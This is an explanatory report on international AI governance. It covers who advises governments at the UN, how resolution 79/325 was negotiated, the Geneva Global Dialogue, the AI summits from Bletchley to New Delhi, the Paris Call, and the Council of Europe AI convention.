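One drawback of making companies subjects of international law is that they would probably gain rights along with duties. Some already have rights under investment treaties. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris used one of these treaties to bring an international claim against Australia over its plain packaging law for cigarettes. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights, but the company was still able to bring it, and Australia has no comparable way to bring one against OpenAI.

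A treaty can nevertheless make private companies pay without giving them this status. Under the 1969 convention on oil pollution from tankers, the shipowner is strictly liable for spills, within limits, and must carry insurance. Victims sue in the national courts of the country that suffered the damage, and the other member countries must recognise the judgment. Under a similar treaty for AI, Australia would not have to prove fault or attribution, and a judgment would be easier to collect abroad. The treaty would help against OpenAI only if the United States joined, and the United States never joined the oil convention.

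## Who sits on the international bodies that advise governments on AI?

A government deciding whether to join a treaty on AI accidents would want advice on how AI systems fail and on what the law could do about it. Since 2023, three international expert groups have advised governments on AI, and the share of lawyers in them varies a lot. The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI had at least seven lawyers among its 39 members. The UN Scientific Panel, which grew out of one of its proposals, appears to have one among 40. The third group, which produces the *International AI Safety Report*, publishes too little about its members for a reliable count.

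### Counting the lawyers

The table counts people as lawyers if their official biography names a law degree or a legal post, such as legal adviser or law professor. The biographies come from the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* and *Panel Members*. The figures for other fields are rougher, because many members have worked in several fields and some biographies mention no degree.

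| Group | People | Law | Computer science, engineering or natural science | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Body, 2023–2024 | 39 | 7 | about 17 | about 15 |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | 40 | 0 | about 34 | about 6 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writers | 33 | no biographies | no biographies | no biographies |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, senior advisers | 24 | no biographies | no biographies | no biographies |

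The rule undercounts lawyers. Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and sat on the Advisory Body, is a lawyer, but the UN biography describes only Dad's campaigning. The problem is worse for the Scientific Panel, because the UN wrote a long paragraph about each Advisory Body member but only two or three sentences about most Panel members. One Panel member turns out to have a doctorate in law, so a fairer comparison is eight lawyers on the Advisory Body and one on the Panel.

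A law degree is also an imperfect measure of legal knowledge. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who sits on the Panel, knows more than most lawyers about how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online, and she helped to draft a UN committee's guidance on the subject.

### The Advisory Body's lawyers

The UN Secretary-General set up the Advisory Body for 12 months from October 2023 and chose its members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who ran AI policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

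Most of the seven lawyers specialised in domestic regulation or worked on technology policy for a company or foundation. Haksoo Ko, a law professor, chaired South Korea's data protection authority. Estela Aranha advised Brazil's justice minister on digital rights, and Zhang Linghan studied the regulation of algorithms at a law university in Beijing. Natasha Crampton had worked in law firms before becoming Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Only the biography of Jimena Viveros, a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court, mentioned work at international courts. Viveros had also worked for the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and was finishing a doctoral thesis on AI, autonomous weapons and international law. This group had the most lawyers, but few of its members had first-hand experience of how an arms control treaty operates.

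The Advisory Body needed lawyers because it had to recommend institutions and a mandate for each. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Scientific Panel describes the Advisory Body as a temporary, policy-oriented group and the Panel as a standing scientific one, which explains much of the difference in their membership.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues list contributors' names and affiliations but not their biographies, and the affiliations can mislead. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, is a philosopher at Inria, a French computing institute. At least two of the 24 senior advisers are lawyers. Lee Tiedrich, of Duke University, was a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, and Vidushi Marda is an Indian lawyer who works on AI and human rights. Other senior advisers without a computing background include the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marietje Schaake,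 a former member of the European Parliament.

Governments influence the report through their nominees on its advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only". The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* lists the panel for an earlier edition. France sent its national coordinator for AI, Germany the head of its main AI research centre and Japan a Sony executive, but Italy sent Andrea Monti, a professor of digital law.

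Three of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, including LawAI, specialise in law. The subject matter has become less legal, however. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, areas where lawyers have detailed rules and many court decisions to draw on. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Scientific Panel's work.

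The two projects are not fully independent. Bengio has a leading role in both, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. The Panel also cites the report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", which is that governments may act too early if they don't wait for evidence and too late if they do. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

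### How the UN chose forty people from 2,600

The UN ran an open call for Panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, about one in 65 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

According to the UN, the selectors looked first for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields". They also considered interdisciplinary perspective, regional and gender balance, the inclusion of developing countries, and nominations from governments. No country could have more than two members, but the UN mentions no comparable limit on any discipline. Most of the successful applicants were computer scientists, as might be expected when the main criterion was expertise in AI.

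At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Choosing a journalist was unusual for a scientific body. Ressa brings long experience of explaining complicated matters to the public, but not legal expertise.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted the members by discipline soon after their appointment. He found "a clear bias" towards computer science and engineering, along with two physicists and one member each from law, philosophy, psychology, medicine, English and environmental science. His categories are debatable. He lists no economist, for example, although the UN describes Leslie Teo as a former chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. But reclassifying a few people wouldn't change the overall result.

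He also compared members' nationalities with where they live. Eight of the 40 members are African by nationality, but only three are based in Africa. Nine are based in the United States, although only two represent it in the UN's count. He doesn't see this as entirely bad, because people keep much of their background when they move. But a lawyer of any nationality who has practised only in California is unlikely to know how a regulator in Senegal works, so residence probably matters more for knowledge of law than for knowledge of machine learning.

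### The Panel's lawyer

The member from law is almost certainly Andrei Neznamov of Russia, though Kherroubi Garcia doesn't name the person and the UN biographies don't identify anyone as the member from law. The UN describes Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank, a large bank controlled by the Russian state, and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. A Russian publication on AI ethics that he edited (Avakian, Byrdin and colleagues, 2025) lists the same employer and commission and says he has a PhD in law.

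Andrey Neznamov has more experience making rules than most members. ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020) credits him as a co-author of Russia's national AI strategy and of its policy on regulating AI and robotics. It also reports that he chaired an international consultation group for the Council of Europe committee that studied possible AI rules before the treaty talks began. Russia was a Council of Europe member then but lost its membership in 2022 after invading Ukraine.

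In a law journal article, *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) present Russia's approach to AI regulation as an alternative to the EU's comprehensive AI Act. They say Russia combines statutes with technical standards and a voluntary code of ethics, and lets companies test some products under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules (a regulatory sandbox).

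The Panel's report similarly recommends a balanced approach to governance that combines binding laws, including sandboxes, with voluntary commitments, standards and codes of ethics. The report doesn't identify who drafted each passage, and many governments favour such a mixture, so the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced the recommendation. All members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The greater concern is that the Panel's only lawyer has no colleague from another legal tradition to disagree with him. An EU lawyer would probably have asked for at least a sentence on the limits of voluntary codes.

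### What the Panel's report says about law

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Section 3.7 covers governance, one of the report's seven subjects, in two pages of short points and a box on open-source models. The Panel identifies more than 40 types of governance instruments, most of which operate inside companies, and finds that they rarely measure whether they work. Some have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. The Panel warns that governance could become symbolic without better measurement.

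Two other findings in the section would affect how someone drafts a rule. The first is that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because tests of the model alone miss a lot. A legislator who accepted this would have to consider which company should do the testing, since the AI Act's duties for the largest models fall mainly on the model's developer, who may not know how other companies will use it. The second is that nobody has yet made "human oversight" a measurable requirement. Laws and codes often use the phrase, but a regulator can't easily enforce it until someone specifies when a person must be able to step in and what they must be able to reverse.

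Elsewhere, the report says that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who controlled an AI agent when it caused harm, but it doesn't suggest how. The question of control was the main difficulty in the Medicare case.

For the most part the Panel keeps its promise not to be "policy-prescriptive" and avoids telling governments which laws to pass, but it does not always manage this. The report calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which is a mild endorsement of the organisation that set the Panel up. It says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also says that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that target and amplify them. A government that disagreed with this last point could fairly reply that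 how urgent something is, compared with everything else a legislature has to do, is a political question. Lawyers spend much of their time distinguishing what the evidence shows from what states should do, and a reader with that habit might have caught these sentences.

In its section on elections, the report lists human rights that AI interference may affect and mistakenly cites articles 8, 9 and 10 of the "European Court of Human Rights". Those articles belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court interprets. The mistake is small and doesn't affect the argument, but a legal editor would certainly have caught it. The Panel was working quickly, but it missed the mistake even though rapporteurs from the UN's human rights office supported its work.

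### The critics

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it on two main grounds in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. All five work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. They disclose that Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

On legal grounds, they criticise the report for dwelling on the weakness of governance frameworks instead of building on instruments already in operation, such as the AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. In their view, describing existing rules as unfit for frontier AI could push states towards reckless, discretionary interventions. They cite as an example the US export-control directive of June 2026, which forced the AI company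 Anthropic to disable two of its models for 18 days, until officials reversed it.

The example doesn't work very well because the directive came before the report, so the report cannot have encouraged it, and none of the four instruments would have governed what the US Commerce Department did. Their broader point is stronger, because the Panel seems to contradict itself. It ends its discussion of human rights by concluding, "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them." But in Section 3.7 it calls current instruments fragmented and insufficient. Both statements could be true, for example if the laws are adequate but few regulators have the staff to enforce them, but the report doesn't reconcile them.

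The Panel also has a partial defence, because there was little evidence on the newest laws. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, for instance, had not yet begun to apply. Where a law had been operating for years, the Panel did use evidence of how it had been applied. It cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which researchers turned into a method for assessing the effect of AI systems on human rights. The Panel could have used more evidence of this kind, which lawyers would have been well placed to find.

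The other criticism is that the report doesn't show that the Panel is independent of companies or of states. Tucker and colleagues make several complaints:

- The Panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions.
- It publishes no declarations of members' interests, although the European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database.
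- Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member has to endorse every point.
- It warns that AI developers test their own products, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.
- It doesn't explain why it emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are priorities of some of its most prominent members.

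They say plainly that none of this is evidence of capture.

The documents that set out how the Panel works answer part of this. The UN's FAQ says that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This addresses the critics' question about whether governments filter the text, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. According to the report, the staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content, even though the UN employed them. The complaint about priorities is partly a matter of emphasis. The seven subjects listed in the press release (United Nations, 2026) include the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety, and the critics credit the report with recognising how concentrated AI power is.

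The answers are weakest on members' interests, because members disclose them to the UN but not to the public. The Panel includes people from Meta, Google DeepMind and Sberbank, and a box on open-source AI in section 3.7 of the report mentions Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. The same section lists AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, among the places where developers and governments already talk. Llama would belong in any history of open models, and a mention in a list is a trivial benefit. Even so, a public register would let readers see the connections without looking up 40 biographies. Tucker and colleagues go further, proposing a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

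### Technical experts or a wider mix?

Before the UN settled the Panel's design, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) called for a stricter separation between science and politics. A committee of 15 to 20 scientists, scholars and technical experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would write the annual report. Four working groups of similar size would support the committee, each with at most three members who had industry ties. A separate council of 40 states would approve the report, and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority or add dissenting footnotes. The proposal drew on the experience of bodies dealing with nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change.

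The attraction is that everyone would know which parts came from experts and which from governments. A small committee can also agree on a text faster than 40 people can. The rule on ties would have excluded the actual Panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as Neznamov, its only lawyer. It would have answered much of the criticism about independence from companies, but the council of states would have made the criticism about independence from governments much harder to answer.

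The proposal doesn't rule out lawyers, since "scholars" could include legal scholars. But its four working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its contribution to the UN's development goals. None would assess laws or other governance instruments, so the body would have little need for lawyers.

The argument for a wider mix of disciplines starts from the kind of questions the Panel answers. Kherroubi Garcia uses the philosopher Mary Midgley's comparison of human life to a large, badly lit aquarium that people can see only through several small windows. In this comparison, each discipline is one window, and relying on a single one is dangerous. This is a good reason to include a variety of disciplines, but it gives little help in deciding how many, because it would justify a seat for almost any subject.

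A more specific reason to include lawyers is that the UN Panel took on governance. It has counted the governance instruments, judged most of them inadequate and promised a separate brief on how well they work. Someone on the team has to be able to read a statute and tell whether a duty binds anyone. The brief also needs economists, political scientists or the minority of legal scholars who do statistical work, because finding out whether a reporting law led companies to report more incidents requires comparing what happened with and without the law. The Panel lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among its evidence gaps, and most of its members have spent their careers on other problems.

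It is reasonable to give computer scientists most of the seats. Every seat for a lawyer is one fewer for someone who can examine a model, and the Panel says that most governments already lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, while foreign ministries have plenty of lawyers. But this doesn't explain why law should have only one seat, when the Panel has two physicists and gives governance as much standing among its subjects as the economy or security.

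The Panel can get legal help without changing its membership by setting up working groups and consulting outside experts informally. Whether it does so for the brief on governance instruments will be a fair indication of how seriously it took the criticism. Members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, so the General Assembly may not have another chance to change the mix of disciplines for more than two years.

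## How do governments debate AI at the UN and at summits?

The UN Scientific Panel assesses the evidence and leaves governments to decide how to respond. Governments discuss the evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Like most international meetings on AI, it had no power to produce a treaty. Ministers gave speeches, experts presented findings, and two ambassadors wrote a summary. Diplomats still argue hard over how such meetings work, because how the final document can be used depends on who writes it and who has to agree to it.

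### Two days in Geneva

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. The General Assembly had already listed seven subjects, and the 2026 co-chairs, López of El Salvador and Tammsaar of Estonia, combined them into four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
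- the gap between countries that have the skills and computing power for AI and those that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether different countries' rules are compatible
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

Each theme had its own session, co-chaired by a government and a non-governmental representative. The sessions on safety and human rights ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to miss one.

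The co-chairs opened the meeting, followed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres; the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock; the heads of the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO; and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa then presented the Panel's report with colleagues from its seven working groups. Governments spoke next, followed by companies, academics and campaigners. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside three and a half hours over the two days for government speeches. At three minutes each, the limit in the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025), that is enough for 70 speakers, fewer than half of the delegations.

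The scientists had a prominent place but no text to work on. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio left policy recommendations to the delegates but told them that the current path of AI development was, in his opinion, "seriously dangerous". The words "in my opinion" separated his own view from the Panel's findings, though a minister listening through an interpreter might easily have missed the distinction.

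Attendance figures vary. The UN's official account gives more than 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers, with delegations from 163 countries, which means 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 people and 170 countries. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, gives 2,200 people and over 100 countries. Gill said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered, which may explain the higher figures.

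The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. Aneja and Gupta (2026) go too far in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* when they refer to the "absence" of the United States, but a country with most of the world's leading AI developers did send an adviser to a meeting that dozens of ministers attended.

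### A summary that nobody negotiated

Tammsaar hoped that the Dialogue would become a "San Francisco moment" for AI, a reference to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter. Delegates to that conference negotiated a treaty over two months, whereas the Geneva meeting lasted two days and the UN had ruled out negotiation in advance. When a reporter asked whether there would be a joint statement, López pointed to the co-chairs' summary, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

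The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary. They found agreement that AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, that deep divides in infrastructure and skills persist, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points have almost no legal weight. Even a soft-law declaration records that its signatories endorsed it, but the summary records only what two ambassadors thought they had heard. It creates no obligations for governments to break. Because governments weren't asked to agree to it, they didn't have to object to sentences they disliked, and they can truthfully deny having accepted its points in Geneva.

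The speeches could matter more than the summary. Customary international law comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires, and lawyers can cite what ministers say on behalf of their states as evidence of that belief. For example, a lawyer could cite a minister's statement that every state must stop companies on its territory from releasing dangerous models. A statement of general support for trustworthy AI wouldn't help much.

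The UN defends the arrangement by saying that every country can take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. This defence is reasonable, because any state could have blocked a negotiated text under the consensus rule, and two days of talks would probably have produced a very bland document or none. Aneja and Gupta reply that many of the harms are already thoroughly documented, and that the Dialogue lacks the legal authority to turn more talk into enforceable commitments. They want it to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. But the co-chairs can't create these unless states agree to them, and the Dialogue is designed not to require states to agree.

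Leaving the text to the co-chairs also lets them decide what it emphasises. In the written consultations, most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first, and safety was one of the four themes. But the word "safe" appears in none of the four areas of convergence, and the closest they come is the protection of children. Nobody in Geneva had a right to propose an amendment. In a negotiation, a government worried about frontier AI could have insisted on a sentence about it, though another government could have insisted on removing it.

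### Six versions of resolution 79/325

The two ambassadors had this freedom because of General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created both the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments did negotiate that text, for eight months in 2025. The Assembly can usually only make recommendations to states, but it can make binding decisions about the UN's own organisation, including which bodies to set up. The wording therefore determined who would control a new institution, and delegations negotiated with that in mind.

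The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks. The hardest question was how much say governments should have over the scientists. Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that it wanted a "tenuous link" between governments and the Panel. The bloc's own statements asked for a stronger link. In February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a structure like that of the climate panel, the IPCC. In March it asked for a plenary of government representatives with leaders elected by states, and strongly rejected a separate committee to select members. The scientists would have been independent within the working groups. Oweke may be describing the bloc's position at the end of the talks.

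Richer countries resisted all of this, and the co-facilitators repeatedly revised the text to find a version that neither side would block. CADE, a civil society project, summarised the earliest versions in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The table tracks the two points that changed most.

| Version (2025) | Who would choose the Panel | What text on AI governance would follow |
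|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Co-chairs' summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, with ten members elected by states and ten appointed by the Secretary-General | Summary, and a General Assembly declaration when the Dialogue meets in New York |
| Second revision, 4 June | General Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's list, which considers states' nominations | Summary, and a chapter in a wider review of UN digital policy |
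| Third revision, June | As before, with at most two members of one nationality | Summary, and a separate General Assembly resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | General Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list, with at most two members of one affiliation, no limit by nationality and no mention of states' nominations | Summary, and a negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | General Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list, with at most two members of one nationality or affiliation and "due consideration" for states' nominations | Summary, and "common understandings" reached in consultations |

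The first revision came closest to what the developing countries wanted. It would have set up a "Plenary on AI", in which all member states would discuss the Panel's work twice a year and give it input. The second revision, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dropped the plenary, which never returned. The Group of 77 said it could not support the second revision.

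The bloc eventually accepted a compromise on smaller points. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has a paragraph on capacity-building, restores states' nominations and provides for intergovernmental consultations in 2027. The Panel's co-chairs also have to update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the Assembly can't approve or amend their reports. At the adoption, the Group of 77 joined the consensus and listed what it had sought, including "a clear outcome for the dialogue", which it does not appear to have obtained. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

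Oweke says that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel and so adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The resolution has no rules for drafting or reviewing a report, or for settling disagreements among members. This vagueness favored the richer countries, which had wanted experts to approve reports, because experts keep that power unless a resolution gives it to governments. An experienced drafter would have seen that the bloc needed an explicit clause.

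The fourth revision of the UN resolution called for negotiations on a "declaration", a recognisable kind of document that governments argue over and adopt. In the last weeks of drafting, this became "common understandings", which could mean a declaration, a list of topics or a few paragraphs in another document. Governments that want a strong result in 2027 and governments that want none can both claim that the resolution supports them.

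Smaller edits look like a legal adviser's work, though the drafts don't record who proposed them. The third revision from the United Nations listed human oversight of AI systems "in compliance with international law" as a topic, which could be read as covering only systems that already comply. The next version changed the phrase to "in a manner that complies with international law", which applies the requirement more clearly to the oversight itself. The third revision also required candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second had only encouraged.

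### What outsiders could change

Organisations outside government had less access to the text. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the talks included one consultation with them, on 18 February. This was a month before there was a draft to comment on. After that they sent written comments. The business group ICC (2025), for example, answered the zero draft with a table that put its proposed edits beside the original wording, as a delegation might.

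In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the British campaign group Global Partners Digital asked for a broader role for outsiders in choosing the Panel, links to the UN's human rights bodies, and a Dialogue whose outcomes were not negotiated by states alone. The final text included neither of the first two. On the third, it requires governments to take "into account" contributions from others when they consult in 2027, but not to follow them. The campaigners and the Group of 77 both disliked the second revision, the campaigners because they thought it gave states too much control, and the bloc because it wanted member states to have the leading role.

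The resolution promised a Dialogue open to all relevant stakeholders, and the co-chairs tried to involve them, but speaking time was short. In *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Davies (2026) thanks an academic from the University of Sheffield for sharing a speaking slot at one of the preparatory meetings. More than 500 of the written submissions to the Dialogue asked for the process to continue after July, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). At the Global Network Initiative's event after the Dialogue, participants asked for more transparency about how their contributions shaped the agenda. The co-chairs could provide this with little effort by publishing a table of the main proposals, with a sentence on what became of each.

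### Why some countries distrust the word "safety"

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, was on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised the Panel and the Dialogue. Dwan told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that AI safety had met considerable pushback. Some developing countries asked whether rich ones were using the idea to keep them from a powerful technology, and whether access to AI would be restricted as it was for nuclear technology under non-proliferation.

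The comparison is to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they were to get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five were to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons, and many developing countries feel that they kept their side of the bargain while others did not. A government with that history will want to know who would have to stop under an AI safety rule and who could carry on.

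Suppose a treaty prohibited anyone from publishing the weights of models above a certain capability. A laboratory in Nairobi would lose a tool it could have downloaded and adapted. The company in California that built the model could still use it and sell access to it. The rule might still be right if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would mainly burden people who had no part in creating the danger. Its drafters could compensate for this, for example by guaranteeing researchers supervised access.

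The dispute also shaped the UN's vocabulary. Resolution 79/325 cites two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 that deal specifically with AI. The United States led one, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China led the other, on capacity-building. Delegates put both phrases in the list of topics for the Dialogue, so each side could see its priority there, but they didn't decide what to do when the two conflict.

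Dwan thinks there is now more agreement on the need to discuss safety and risk management. The consultations before the Dialogue only partially support this, since governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. But safety and capacity-building partly overlap. Ressa told ministers in Geneva that most of their countries can't yet test or audit AI systems. A country needs much the same engineers and computers to check a model as to build on it, so money for national testing laboratories would satisfy both sides, although it wouldn't help with rules that deliberately restrict access.

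### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits take place outside the UN. The host decides whom to invite and leads the drafting, and each government then chooses whether to endorse the text. A government that refuses can't stop the others from endorsing it, but hosts still soften the wording to attract important countries.

Britain held the first summit, called the "AI Safety Summit", at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that warned of potentially "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. Scientists had a lasting influence there, because governments agreed to support the expert assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Campaigners had much less influence, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the meeting excluded the people most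 affected by AI.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the most specific promises came from companies. Sixteen AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. Most of them published a framework by the next summit. But each company set its own limits, so a developer could keep its promise by setting high ones.

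The Paris summit of February 2025, called the "AI Action Summit", focused more on investment and inclusion. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not cover national security enough.

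The United States returned to endorsing summit declarations at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China and Britain. It emphasised wider access to AI and relied on voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created no such governance, so the United States could sign it without contradicting him. The number of signatories is a poor measure of a declaration's strength, since countries sign more readily when less is required of them.

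### The Paris Call and a deadline of one year

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

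Companies and states signed the same document, which is one sign that it isn't a treaty, since companies can't be parties to one in the ordinary sense. The words "where appropriate" probably matter more. Because no one is named to judge what is appropriate, each signatory can decide for itself, and a company that skips outside testing can always say that testing wasn't appropriate in that case. A lawyer trying to strengthen the promise would name the models that need testing and require written reasons for any exception, but the companies might then have refused to sign. The promise of shared alerts has more practical value, because other signatories will eventually find out if a company kept a serious incident to itself.

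Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can propose a negotiation, but governments would have to provide the mandate for it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

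The nearest thing they have is the paragraph on "common understandings" in resolution 79/325. The co-chairs for 2027, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations on these understandings, and the second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May. The results then feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. That fits the Secretary-General's deadline, but the mandate covers only "priority areas" and doesn't mention oversight. The review may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Delegations could produce a political text on this basis, but an independent body with inspection powers would need a new General Assembly decision or a treaty.

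## What have treaty negotiations on AI produced?

Governments have brought three AI projects to treaty talks or close to them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, finished a convention on AI in 2024. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. China proposed a new international organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. The lawyers on each project started from a different body of law, which largely determined what they could agree on and what they never discussed.

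### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work in 2022 under Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat who had studied history and literature. The Council had already produced the European Convention on Human Rights and the first binding treaty on data protection, so the committee's delegates, many of them government lawyers, began by asking how AI could interfere with existing rights rather than which AI systems are most dangerous.

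According to Data Phoenix, the participants included all 46 member states, the EU, five observers (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States) and six other countries, including Australia and Israel. Another 68 representatives came from civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations. The observers had influence because the members wanted them to sign the treaty. In early 2023, after the United States objected to revealing its negotiating positions to outsiders, the committee moved the drafting to a group that only prospective parties could attend. Campaigners could still comment in the full meetings but no longer heard the bargaining.

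The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind public authorities and let each government decide whether to extend it to business. Several other countries outside the EU, including Britain and Canada, were sympathetic. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover both. Each side's position suited its domestic law. The EU was about to adopt the AI Act, whose draft already covered companies, while the United States had no general federal law on AI and would probably have needed Congress to pass one.

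Under the final text (Council of Europe, 2024), each party "shall apply" the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. On signing or ratifying, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to this activity or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change this declaration at any time.

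Suppose a bank uses an AI system that rejects loan applicants because of their ethnic origin. A government that had extended the principles to companies would have to protect the applicants under the convention's rules on equality, transparency and remedies. A government that had chosen other measures could claim that an older discrimination law, or perhaps a code of conduct, addressed the risk. This claim would be hard to disprove, because the convention has no test for which measures are appropriate. But the declarations are public, so other parties can at least compare them.

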